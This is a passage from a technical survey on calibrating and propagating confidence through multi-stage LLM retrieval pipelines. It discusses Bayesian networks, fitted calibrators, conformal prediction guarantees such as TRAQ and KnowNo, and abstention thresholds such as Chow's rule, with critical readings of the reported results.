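Most of the gain comes from the distances, which help indicate whether the search is still addressing the question. The learned weights improve on the simpler version by only 0.009, and they need hand-labelled runs, which Zhao and colleagues describe as slow and costly to produce. The benefit was also small for GPT-4o outside StrategyQA. On HotpotQA, for example, its AUROC rose only from 0.772 to 0.778.

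The average can understate compounding error, because adding steps can lower it even though each new step is another chance to fail. Three equally weighted steps with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 score 0.49. Adding three more steps at 0.2 lowers the score to 0.37, although the bad step is still there. SAUP also has no natural scale, and Zhao and colleagues report only AUROC.

### A Bayesian network over the stages

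Finkel and colleagues' Bayesian network carried each stage's possible outputs forward. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller network, since each stage is either OK or FAIL. Its stages are a planner, an evaluator that judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and a generator.

For the planner and the evaluator, the system resamples each stage's output, ten times by default, and measures how far the new outputs lie from the original in an embedding space. For the generator, it asks the model whether it is sure of its answer and uses the probability of "yes". The network then combines the three signals and counts the final answer as OK only if every stage is OK. Unless the network also models dependence between the stages, this rule amounts to multiplying the three probabilities.

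The rule itself needs no labelled questions. Donaldson and colleagues tested it on 200 questions from each of two datasets. The table compares its results with those from the generator's signal alone.

| Dataset and model | Generator: AUROC, ECE | Network: AUROC, ECE | Network: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.588, 0.37 | 0.559, 0.48 | 0.48 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.621, 0.42 | 0.608, 0.49 | 0.48 |
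| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.699, 0.25 | 0.716, 0.14 | 0.20 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.715, 0.27 | 0.724, 0.11 | 0.18 |

On StrategyQA, the network did worse than the generator on both measures, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. The planner's and evaluator's signals ranked answers slightly worse than chance there, but the rule gave them as much influence as the generator's. On HotpotQA, the gains in AUROC were at most 0.017, which is less than the standard error of about 0.04 for each AUROC on 200 questions.

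Donaldson and colleagues conclude that propagation helps most when uncertainty accumulates over several steps of reasoning. But the better calibration on HotpotQA may have a simpler explanation, which is that the models were right much less often there, so a rule that lowers confidence brought it closer to their actual accuracy.

Their proposed remedy is a "noisy-OR" rule, in which a failure at stage *i* spoils the answer only with probability *w<sub>i</sub>*. If the stages fail independently,

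$$P(\text{right}) = \prod_i \bigl(1 - w_i(1-p_i)\bigr)$$

A weight of 1 for every stage restores the original rule, and a weight of 0 ignores a stage. Weights in between allow for errors that later stages correct. But the system has to learn these weights from questions whose final answers are labeled right or wrong, and the same data could be used to fit the final confidence directly.

### Fitting to the final answer

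For a direct fit, a developer runs the complete pipeline on past questions, records every signal and whether the final answer was right, and fits a model that predicts correctness from the signals. One choice is the logistic fit used for retrieval scores, now with one weight per signal and a single intercept.

In the two-stage example, this would learn to map the retriever's two values to 0.91 and 0.46 without anyone working out how the stages interact. If the pipeline chooses among several drafts, the recorded runs must include that selection step, because selection changes what a score means.

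*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) applies this approach to agents. Its method, HTC, computes 48 features from the token probabilities of every step, including how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its values at the first and last steps, and the number of steps. HTC-Reduced drops the features that do not help. Zhang and colleagues argue that confidence at the last step alone tends to be too high because it leaves out the chance that an earlier step failed, as the 0.95 for "1987" did.

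The table compares HTC-Reduced with last-step confidence after temperature scaling, on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE).

| Dataset | Last step, rescaled: ECE, AUROC | HTC-Reduced: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.068, 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.102, 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.436, 0.628 | 0.031, 0.644 |

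The large improvement on HLE is only weak evidence that the extra features help. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, so it can lower an overconfident score toward 0.5 but not below it, and only about a tenth of the HLE answers seem to have been right. Any fit with an intercept could correct the remaining overconfidence. An intercept cannot change AUROC, which rose by only 0.016 on HLE but by nearly 0.1 on GPQA. The labels came from a language model that agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, so an ECE of 0.03 means close agreement with that model's labels rather than with the truth.

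An independent test supports HTC's ranking gains more than its calibration gains. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared HTC with calibrated token probability on three kinds of coding task and three models. HTC had the higher AUROC in all nine combinations, averaging 0.70 against 0.55, but the lower ECE in only four. A logistic fit to the model's internal activations at each action averaged an AUROC of 0.76, but developers using a commercial interface normally don't have access to those activations.

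HTC's features all come from token probabilities. These may look normal when the generator produces a high-confidence answer from the wrong passage, because most of the uncertainty is then about which passage is right. A confidence model fitted for a retrieval pipeline therefore needs at least one signal about the retrieved evidence.

### Combined scores in retrieval systems

The score in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) includes one such signal. It is a logistic model with four inputs: the answer's perplexity (how surprising its tokens are on average), its mean token probability, its minimum token probability, and "semantic drift", the distance between the embeddings of the answer and the retrieved passages. The model predicts whether the passages fail to support the answer, not whether the answer is wrong.

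Ansari and Agrahari tested four models on two datasets. To create unsupported answers, they had a model change one detail, such as a name or a date, and they matched supported and unsupported answers by length. Compared with a logistic fit to perplexity alone, the combined score lowered the average Brier score from 0.187 to 0.150 and the average ECE from 0.072 to 0.035. However, it did not rank answers better, with an average AUROC of 0.862 against 0.867 for perplexity. Some of the calibration gain may therefore come from the combined score's greater flexibility, since three of its inputs are different functions of the same token probabilities, which together can fit a curve that perplexity alone cannot.

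On RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people had checked for support, the combined score's AUROC fell to 0.643, compared with 0.632 for mean token probability alone. Edited answers are probably easier to detect than the mistakes models make on their own.

Perplexity had a more serious problem when the generator received only one passage. Its AUROC fell to 0.285 for Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA and to 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, so unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones. The second figure is very uncertain because only 7 of the 100 answers were supported. With two passages, both figures returned to about 0.75. Ansari and Agrahari explain the drop by saying that a model with too little evidence answers fluently from memory.

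An ordinary logistic model gives each signal one fixed weight, so it cannot represent a signal that reverses its meaning when retrieval fails. Adding a product term solves this. With *g* for the generator's confidence and *s* for a retrieval signal,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = b + w_1 g + w_2 s + w_3\, g s$$

The weight on *g* is then *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*s*, which can be large after a good search and close to zero or negative after a bad one. Estimating this weight requires enough failed searches among the labelled questions.

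*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) keeps the retrieval and generation signals separate. A filter first removes passages with low retrieval scores, using a threshold meant to keep about 90% of the correct ones. A logistic classifier then uses the generator's attention to each remaining passage to predict whether the answer is factually consistent. A developer can see which stage is in doubt, but the user gets no single probability.

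The study also shows how one stage's decision affects the next. Filtering raised the share of consistent answers from 53.0% to 59.5% on ExpertQA, but lowered it from 65.3% to 49.7% on TAT-QA, a set of financial questions for which the retriever often missed the right passage. Turning on the filter would therefore change both the inputs and the error rate for a classifier fitted without it.

The classifier's best AUROC was 0.77 on datasets like those in its training, and it dropped by up to 16 points on others. (The paper's abstract describes this as a 77% chance of detecting an inconsistent answer, but AUROC measures ranking.) Including attention to the question and the system's instructions raised the best AUROC to 0.82. Geissler and colleagues advise against this version because it may partly learn which subjects tend to produce errors. That information is legitimate for end-to-end confidence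 as long as the mix of subjects stays the same.

### Confidence over several search rounds

Systems that search repeatedly can also ask the model for its confidence along the way. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this after each search and again after the answer. Before any calibration training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was overconfident after its last search (ECE 0.39) and more overconfident after answering (0.52).

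The later confidence statement depends heavily on the earlier one, so the two are not independent evidence. When Xu and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at the earlier statement with the average state from correct runs, the later confidence rose by up to 0.36 on a scale of 1 to 9. The same replacement at the end of the answer raised it by at most 0.07.

DualStake trains the model by reinforcement learning to improve both statements. For stated confidence *c* and answer quality *q* (word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1), each statement earns the reward

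$$R = (2q-1)\,\min\bigl(\max(c,\,0.1),\,0.9\bigr)$$

This reward is not a proper scoring rule, although Xu and colleagues say such rules inspired it. If an answer is fully right with probability *p* and otherwise scores zero, the expected reward is (2*p* − 1) times the clipped confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 0.9 or more, and one with a 40% chance by stating 0.1 or less. With a reward based on the Brier score, the expected reward would be highest at 0.6 and 0.4. The table gives averages over eight question-answering datasets for Qwen2.5-7B.

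| Training | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.518 | 0.552 | 0.497 |
| Accuracy only, then temperature scaling | 0.151 | 0.538 | 0.249 |
| Accuracy and a Brier-based reward (RLCR) | 0.188 | 0.682 | 0.258 |
| DualStake | 0.178 | 0.712 | 0.220 |

Temperature scaling has the lowest ECE but mostly moves scores towards 0.5, so it hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. DualStake ranks answers much better, with no loss of accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Brier-based reward gave better calibration (ECE 0.134 against 0.160), while DualStake gave better ranking (AUROC 0.742 against 0.664), as one would expect from a reward that favours extreme values.

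The confidence after the last search contributes little to these results. Rewarding only the confidence after the answer gave an ECE of 0.172 and an AUROC of 0.700. Xu and colleagues also attribute a large improvement to the limits of 0.1 and 0.9, but their results for DualStake without those limits match the results for training on accuracy alone on all four measures, which may be a reporting error.

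### Keeping the fit valid

A calibrator describes only the pipeline it was fitted on. In the two-stage example, both generators have the same overall accuracy and report the same calibrated confidence of 0.80, so testing the second one alone would not reveal that replacing the first with it makes the calibrator wrong. After the replacement, answers that the calibrator scores at 0.46 would be right 58% of the time.

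A change in the mix of questions does less harm if the calibrator's inputs reflect it. If the share of questions with a retrieval probability of 0.35 rises from a quarter to a half, the first generator's accuracy falls to 69%. Its own confidence of 0.80 is then too high, but the calibrator's fitted values of 0.91 and 0.46 still hold.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, HTC-Reduced transferred well to some datasets and badly to others. When fitted on SimpleQA, it worked about as well on HotpotQA as a version fitted there (ECE 0.070 against 0.082). On GPQA, it did worse than a version fitted on GPQA in both ECE (0.304 against 0.102) and AUROC (0.629 against 0.706). When fitted on MMLU-Pro and tested on HLE, it had an ECE of 0.504, against 0.031 for a version fitted on HLE, but the same AUROC. Because the ranking had transferred, much of that calibration error probably came from the lower success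 rate on HLE, which a new intercept can correct.

Fitting a new intercept does not always fully correct calibration for a new agent. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) tested predictors on agents built on models that were not in the training data. Calibration errors were strongly related to the new agent's success rate, but some remained after a correction for that rate.

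The main cost of a refit is labelling. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), fitting a logistic model with 50 features took less than a minute. The published sample sizes show what researchers have used rather than a tested minimum:

- Zhang and colleagues compared methods on 100 to 400 labelled runs. HTC's error was lower and much steadier than that of neural networks at these sizes.
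- *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) used 500 labelled questions to fit a curve with a single input.

A calibrator with fewer inputs needs fewer labels to fit, and *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) makes this argument for simple linear calibrators where labels are scarce. Checking the calibrator can take more labels than fitting it. It takes roughly 200 answers with a stated confidence of about 0.8 to estimate their true accuracy to within three percentage points. If a fifth of all answers fall near that value, the developer has to label about 1,000 randomly chosen answers to get those 200.

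## Conformal guarantees for a whole pipeline

A fitted calibrator gives each answer a probability, but nothing guarantees that the fit is good. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of labelled questions to return a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, and it has a mathematical guarantee. At an error level of 10%, the set has at least a 90% chance of containing a right answer, provided that the new questions resemble the labelled ones. This holds even for small samples and poor models.

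### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts from a nonconformity score *s*(*x*, *y*), which is higher the worse a candidate answer *y* fits a question *x*. One minus the share of sampled answers that agree with *y* is a simple choice. The developer sets aside a calibration set of *n* questions with known right answers and computes the score of the right answer to each. For an error level *α*, the threshold *τ* is the *k*th smallest of these scores, with

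$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set for a new question contains every candidate that scores no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \tau \,\}$$

With 99 calibration questions and a 10% error level, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. To see why this works, we can add the new question to the 99 old ones and rank the scores of all 100 right answers. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise that probability. Questions drawn independently from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but last year's questions and this year's may not be.

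Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.8. In the running example, "1987" has a probability of 0.695 and "1991" has 0.27, so their scores are 0.305 and 0.73. The set includes both and excludes the less likely answers. If the system had drafted from passage A alone, "1987" would have scored 0.05 and been the only answer in the set.

The guarantee would still hold with that shortcut if the calibration runs used it too, but the threshold would probably rise. An answer that never appears among the samples scores 1. If the right answer is missing from the samples on ten or more of the 99 calibration questions, the 90th smallest score is 1 and the set must include every possible answer. An uninformative score has the same effect. Conformal prediction therefore gives larger sets when the signals are weak, and it cannot produce a useful set if the right answer is too often missing from the pipeline's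 samples.

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, and a developer has only one. With 99 questions, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across calibration sets, and about 6% of sets give coverage below 85%. A stricter guarantee, called PAC (probably approximately correct), limits the chance that coverage falls below the target to a chosen level. For example, with 400 calibration questions, guaranteeing 90% coverage with 99% confidence requires a threshold that gives about 93% on average.

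### A set of passages, then a set of answers

Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, applied this to a retriever and a generator together, in what they describe as the first end-to-end correctness guarantee for RAG. The system works in three steps:

1. It keeps every passage whose inner product with the question is above a threshold. The threshold comes from calibration questions for which annotators have marked the most relevant passage, and its error level is *α*<sub>Ret</sub>.
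2. For each passage in that set, the generator samples 30 answers. The system groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and keeps the groups with a large enough share of the samples. This threshold comes from samples drawn with the marked passage in the prompt, and its error level is *α*<sub>LLM</sub>.
3. The final set is the union of the answer sets for all the passages.

The proof adds the two error levels. Let *p*\* be the most relevant passage and *r*\* a right answer. The union can miss *r*\* only if the passage set misses *p*\* or the answer set built from *p*\* misses *r*\*, so

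$$P(r^* \text{ missed}) \le P(p^* \text{ missed}) + P(r^* \text{ missed given } p^*) \le \alpha_{\text{Ret}} + \alpha_{\text{LLM}} = \alpha$$

Here "given *p*\*" means that the generator's prompt contains *p*\*. The two failures need not be independent. In the running example, a passage set with both A and B leads to an answer set with both 1987 and 1991, so the final output keeps the alternative that a best-guess hand-off would discard.

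Any division of the error budget gives a valid guarantee, but some produce smaller sets. Li and colleagues searched for a good division with Bayesian optimisation, which tries a few divisions and uses the results to choose the next ones. They ran the search on separate questions, because choosing the division on the calibration questions would invalidate the guarantee.

They tested the system with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SQuAD and the biomedical dataset BioASQ. The retriever supplied 20 passages per question. Measured coverage was usually above the target, partly because the generator sometimes found the right answer without the relevant passage. Tuning the budget made the sets 16.2% smaller on average at target levels of 80% and 90%. That average includes the stricter PAC version, whose sets shrank more. In the published GPT-3.5 results, the average reduction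 was about 10% for the ordinary version and 17% for the PAC version.

The table gives the average number of different meanings in a set for GPT-3.5 after tuning.

| Dataset | 50% target | 80% target | 90% target | 90% target, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 2.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 3.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| TriviaQA | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| SQuAD | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 21.3 |

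Ten candidate answers are a lot for a user to read, and the sets can be much larger. On TriviaQA at the 90% target, Llama-2's sets averaged 118 meanings. One cause may be the retriever's use of a single threshold for all questions. A dense retriever's scores are not comparable between questions, so the threshold admits too many passages for some and too few for others. The guarantee still holds on average, but the sets are larger than they would need to be if the scores were comparable.

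The tests also left out the questions the pipeline was most likely to get wrong. Li and colleagues kept only questions for which the relevant passage was among the top 20 and at least one of the 30 answers sampled from that passage was correct. The proof requires both conditions, since no threshold can recover an answer that is missing from the samples. But on BioASQ, the retriever found a relevant passage for only 75.7% of the questions in its own test set. If coverage were 90% on those questions and zero on the rest, it would be 68% overall. The figure would be higher if some questions were answered correctly without the relevant passage, and lower if the generator could not answer some questions even with it.

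The standard for a correct answer was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if its Rouge-1 score, a measure of shared words, was above 0.3. If the reference is "3 May 1987", the answer "3 May 1991" shares two of three words and scores 0.67, so it would count as correct. Some of the sets that met the target may therefore have contained no correct answer.

Li and colleagues suggest retrieving more passages to relax the first condition. For the second, they add "I do not know" to the answer set when a classifier predicts that the generator cannot answer. The classifier was correct on 95% of its test questions, but its input includes the relevant passage, so it does not address failed searches. Computation is another obstacle, because a typical set of about 15 passages requires some 450 sampled answers for one question.

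### Calibrating the largest stage score

Adding error levels assumes the worst case, in which the stages never fail on the same question. If two stages each have a 5% error level and always fail together, the pipeline fails 5% of the time, and its sets are larger than a 10% error level requires. If the stages fail independently, the sum is only slightly too high. Two stages at 5% give a pipeline failure rate of 9.75%, and ten stages at 1% give about 9.6%, compared with a sum of 10% in both cases.

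A developer can avoid the worst-case assumption by calibrating all the stages at once. For calibration question *i*, let *s<sub>k,i</sub>* be the score of the right output at stage *k*, computed with the right outputs from earlier stages as input. The largest of these scores is

$$M_i = \max_k s_{k,i}$$

Split conformal prediction then works on the *M<sub>i</sub>* as it does on any single score. With 99 questions and a 10% error level, *τ* is the 90th smallest *M<sub>i</sub>*. For a new question, *M* is at most *τ* with probability of at least 90%, and

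$$M \le \tau \iff s_1 \le \tau,\; s_2 \le \tau,\; \dots,\; s_K \le \tau$$

If every stage keeps all outputs that score at most *τ*, there is at least a 90% chance that the right output is kept at every stage. The calibration data already reflect how often the stages fail together, so the allowed 10% error rate does not have to be divided among them.

The scores have to be on comparable scales. If the retriever's scores run from 0 to 100 and the generator's from 0 to 1, the retriever determines nearly every maximum, and the resulting threshold lets through every answer from the generator. Converting each score to a percentile using separate data would remove this problem.

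*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to robots that follow written instructions. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The prediction set contains every option that the model gives a high enough probability. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, for example when the instruction is to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter.

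What a robot does at one step of a plan affects what it sees at the next, so the steps are not exchangeable, but complete tasks can be. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole plans, scoring each by the model's lowest probability for a correct step, which is equivalent to using the largest nonconformity score. The robot can then apply the threshold one step at a time without information about later steps. Similarly, a retriever could pass on its set before the generator has produced anything.

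KnowNo guarantees a success rate for the task itself, because a person picks the right option whenever the set contains it. If the right step was not among the four proposals, the person can choose the fifth option and supply it. This covers the case that Li and colleagues excluded, but only if the helper is always right. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples to set the threshold so that the guaranteed rate holds with 99% confidence. They report that their robots needed 10–24% less help than with other methods. They also cite a theorem that the sets are smallest on average when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Calibration upstream therefore makes a conformal system more useful, even though the guarantee does not depend on it.

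*PASC* (Kotte, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies the largest-score method to a text-processing pipeline. One model finds names in a sentence, another links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and a third assigns it a type, such as person or organisation. With 1,000 calibration sentences and 500 test sentences from news articles, the paper reports the following "end-to-end coverage".

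| Error level | Target | Each stage calibrated separately | Error budget divided equally | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

At the 20% level, the method misses its target by 3.4 points on 500 sentences. Kotte presents this as a range where dividing the budget works better, but the theorem should hold at every error level. Chance could explain the shortfall, but a check in the paper's appendix points to another cause. At the 5% level, the name-finding stage alone reached 90.6%, but it averaged 95.0% when Kotte pooled and reshuffled the calibration and test sentences. The gap is more than three standard deviations, so the original groups were probably not exchangeable.

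The definition of the scores is a bigger problem. The name-finding score is one minus the probability of the *predicted* tag, the linking score uses the top-ranked entry, and the typing score uses the most probable type. None of them uses the correct label, so the table reports only the share of sentences on which the pipeline was confident enough to pass the threshold. A pipeline that was always wrong with 99% confidence would do very well on this measure. On Twitter posts, the largest-score method reached 100%, which Kotte treats as a sign of robustness, but this means only that every post passed, whether or not its labels were right. Kotte concedes in an appendix that the method does not make an incorrect pipeline correct and calibrates only the chance that an output meets the acceptance rule.

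The derivation is sound and would give a real guarantee if it used scores for the right labels. The two scores in TRAQ could work if they were put on a common scale. Kotte's experiment does not test how large the resulting sets would be.

### Bounds on risk and guarantees about evidence

Some related methods guarantee something other than a right answer in a set. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, treated the retriever and generator as one unit and bounded its average risk. They defined the risk of an output as one minus its ROUGE-L score, another measure of word overlap with a reference text. If the average risk on *N* calibration examples is *R̂*, then with confidence 1 − *δ* the true average is at most the value *b* above *R̂* that solves

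$$\hat{R}\,\log\frac{\hat{R}}{b} + (1-\hat{R})\log\frac{1-\hat{R}}{1-b} = \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

C-RAG uses this bound or a second one based on the binomial distribution, whichever is lower. An average risk of 0.30 on 1,000 examples gives a bound of about 0.33 with 90% confidence. The bound describes the system's average performance and does not show which individual answers are doubtful.

Kang and colleagues also derived a bound for new data that differ from the calibration data by a limited amount, measured by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The bound stayed informative up to a distance of 0.2, but a developer seldom knows how far next month's questions will drift. Their tests used Llama-2-7B on four text-generation datasets, with the retriever supplying worked examples for the model to imitate. They also proved that retrieval lowers the bound, but their proof assumes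 a single-layer transformer.

Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, moved the guarantee to the hand-off between retriever and generator. They split the retrieved documents into 500-character snippets and discarded those with poor relevance scores. They set the threshold using relevant snippets from a calibration set, so that a relevant snippet is kept with at least the chosen probability. They tested two relevance scores, the cosine similarity of embeddings and a rating by GPT-4o. Both filters met their targets on two document collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME. The table gives the share of text removed and the F1 score of the final answers on NeuCLIR, based on facts that people had listed.

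| Target share of relevant snippets kept | Embedding score: F1, text removed | GPT-4o rating: F1, text removed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.69, 0% | 0.69, 0% |
| 95% | 0.72, 22% | 0.71, 47% |
| 90% | 0.70, 35% | 0.70, 58% |
| 80% | 0.68, 53% | 0.68, 58% |

The filter is useful because it roughly halves the prompt with little effect on quality, but its guarantee is little evidence that an answer is right. At the 90% target, an answer that needs three snippets may get all of them only 70% of the time. The guarantee also averages over snippets, so a question with thirty relevant snippets counts thirty times as much as a question with one. Llama 3.3-70B, which also wrote the answers, labeled which snippets were relevant, and Chakraborty and colleagues checked a tenth of its labels by hand.

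They contrast their method with fixed cosine thresholds. A cut-off of 0.50 kept 76% of relevant snippets on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points across questions. But the conformal filter with embeddings is also a fixed cosine threshold, chosen from labelled data to keep 90% on average. Choosing the threshold this way doesn't reduce the variation between questions.

A passage can also contradict a claim, so *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) returns two sets of passages for each claim, one for support and one for refutation. In one example, the claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain day. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 and belongs in the support set, while another gives 40,627 and belongs in the refutation set. An NLI model scores the passages. Each calibration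 claim takes the score of its best valid passage, so each set contains at least one valid passage with probability 1 − *α*, provided that the search has found one. If both kinds of evidence are available, the two error levels add, so both sets succeed with probability at least 1 − 2*α*.

On VitaminC, a dataset built around such contradictory revisions, the support sets succeeded 92.1% of the time and the refutation sets 92.9%, against a target of 90%. Both succeeded on 84.3% of the claims that had evidence on both sides, against a guaranteed minimum of 80%. This is close to the rate that independent failures would give, so adding the error levels loosened the guarantee only slightly. Fewer than half the passages in a typical support set supported the claim.

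The guarantee did not carry over to FEVER, a collection of factual claims. The table gives the success rate of the support sets for each combination of calibration and test data, again with a target of 90%.

| Calibrated on | Tested on VitaminC | Tested on FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 91.9% | 93.5% |
| FEVER | 77.9% | 83.3% |

Sets calibrated on FEVER fall short of their targets even when tested on FEVER. The worst result was for refutation, where only 67.3% of sets succeeded against a target of 80%. Jenkins and Cardei attribute the shortfall to differences between the Wikipedia pages behind the claims. Shuffling the claims raised the success rate for support to 88.6%, which fits that explanation, but refutation still reached only 83.6% at the 90% target. If shuffling had made the calibration and test claims exchangeable, the average success rate should have been about 90% or higher,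 so part of the gap remains unexplained.

The system also labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecided, but the guarantee does not cover these verdicts. With a weaker NLI model, the support sets on VitaminC still succeeded 87.7% of the time, but verdict accuracy fell from 89.8% to 51.6%. In a small trial of a complete pipeline, a generator's answers to 60 questions yielded 194 claims, and the search found no supporting passage for 176 of them. Most of these were remarks about missing context, which makes the trial unrepresentative. The system marked more than half of the unsupported claims as supported, and it never abstained on the 142 claims with no evidence either way.

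### What the 90% applies to

A set-based guarantee holds on average over questions. If four fifths of the questions are easy and their sets always contain a right answer, coverage can be 90% overall but only 50% on the remaining fifth. Calibrating separately for each type of question helps if the developer can identify the types and has enough labels for each. Jenkins and Cardei grouped the FEVER claims by the first letter of the Wikipedia page's title and set a separate support threshold for each group with at least 30 calibration examples, which raised the success rate from 83.3% to 86.9%.

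A set with only one answer can also mislead, because that answer need not have a 90% chance of being right. Suppose that 60% of the sets contain one answer, which is right 85% of the time, and that the larger sets contain a right answer 97.5% of the time. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but the single-answer sets, which seem the most certain, are the least reliable. KnowNo's robots act without help when the set has one answer, so the promised success rate, which applies to all tasks together, may not hold for the tasks a robot does alone.

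Changes that make a fitted calibrator wrong, such as new kinds of questions or a different retriever, can also break exchangeability. The sets would look the same afterwards, so the developer has to label some recent questions and count how many of their sets contain a right answer.

A valid guarantee for a set of answers can be lost when the last stage writes the reply. In the running example, the set contains 1987 and 1991. If the writer reports only "1987", the probability that the reply is right is 0.695, however reliable the set was. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is who appeared with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*. The set has five names, including Lady Gaga and Garland herself, and the correct one is James Mason. A writer that picks the most likely member of such a set usually gives the answer the pipeline would have given without the set.

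The writer can keep the guarantee by reporting the whole set, as in "1987 or 1991", though this is hardly practical with ten candidates. For longer answers, conformal methods can instead remove doubtful claims until the remaining text meets a stated standard, so the user gets a shorter answer rather than a list of alternatives.

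## Abstaining, escalating and removing doubtful claims

When a pipeline's confidence in its final answer is low, it can decline to reply, pass the question to a stronger model or a person, or delete the least reliable parts of a long answer. Each of these choices needs a confidence threshold, and the best threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### When to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers only if a confidence signal reaches a threshold. Each threshold gives an answer rate, which many papers call coverage, and an error rate among the answers given. Lowering the threshold raises the answer rate and, if the signal ranks answers well, the error rate too. Plotting the error rate against the answer rate shows the trade-offs available with that signal.

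Suppose a calibrated confidence score takes five values, each on a fifth of the questions. The table shows points on the curve as the threshold falls. The last column assumes a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.2 for an abstention and 0 for a right answer.

| Lowest confidence answered | Answer rate | Error among answers | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 5% | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | 40% | 10% | 0.16 |
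| 0.70 | 60% | 17% | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 25% | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 34% | 0.34 |

The cheapest threshold follows from a short argument. If an answer is right with probability *p*, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, while abstaining costs *c*. The system should therefore answer when

$$1 - p \le c$$

The decision on one question doesn't affect the others, so following this rule on each question also minimises the total cost. With *c* = 0.2, the system should answer when its confidence is at least 0.8, which corresponds to the second row of the table. If it answered 60% of the questions, the average error would still be below 20%, but each added question would have a 30% chance of error.

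This is Chow's rule. Chow studied abstention in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read scanned business documents (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025, *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*). In the running example, "1987" has a 0.305 chance of being wrong, so at *c* = 0.2 the system should abstain. With a best-guess hand-off that reports 0.95 confidence, it would answer.

The rule compares the chance of error with the penalty for abstaining, so it needs a calibrated probability. The inflated signal from the earlier comparison gave 0.95 to six right answers and 0.85 to four wrong ones. It ranks the answers perfectly, but all ten values exceed 0.8, so the system answers everything and incurs a total penalty of 4. With corrected values of 1 for the right answers and 0 for the wrong ones, it would abstain on the four wrong answers and incur a total penalty of 0.8.

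A developer with labelled questions could instead search for the threshold on the raw signal that minimizes total loss, and would find one between 0.85 and 0.95. The same threshold is best for every *c* between 0 and 1 because this signal scores every right answer above every wrong one. Most signals score some wrong answers above some right ones, and the best threshold then usually depends on *c*. An assistant that answers questions about both film titles and drug doses would need a separate search for each, because *c* differs between them. With a calibrated probability, the threshold is 1 − *c*.

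### Judging whether the passages suffice

An obvious rule for RAG is to abstain whenever the passages lack enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this would work. In the paper, a context is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is right, so a model can judge sufficiency without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

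The leading models in the study answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from what the models had learned in training, while others combined a partial clue in the passages with background knowledge or were lucky guesses between two options. A rule that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. But the models' own abstentions were not a reliable alternative, because retrieved text made them abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%.

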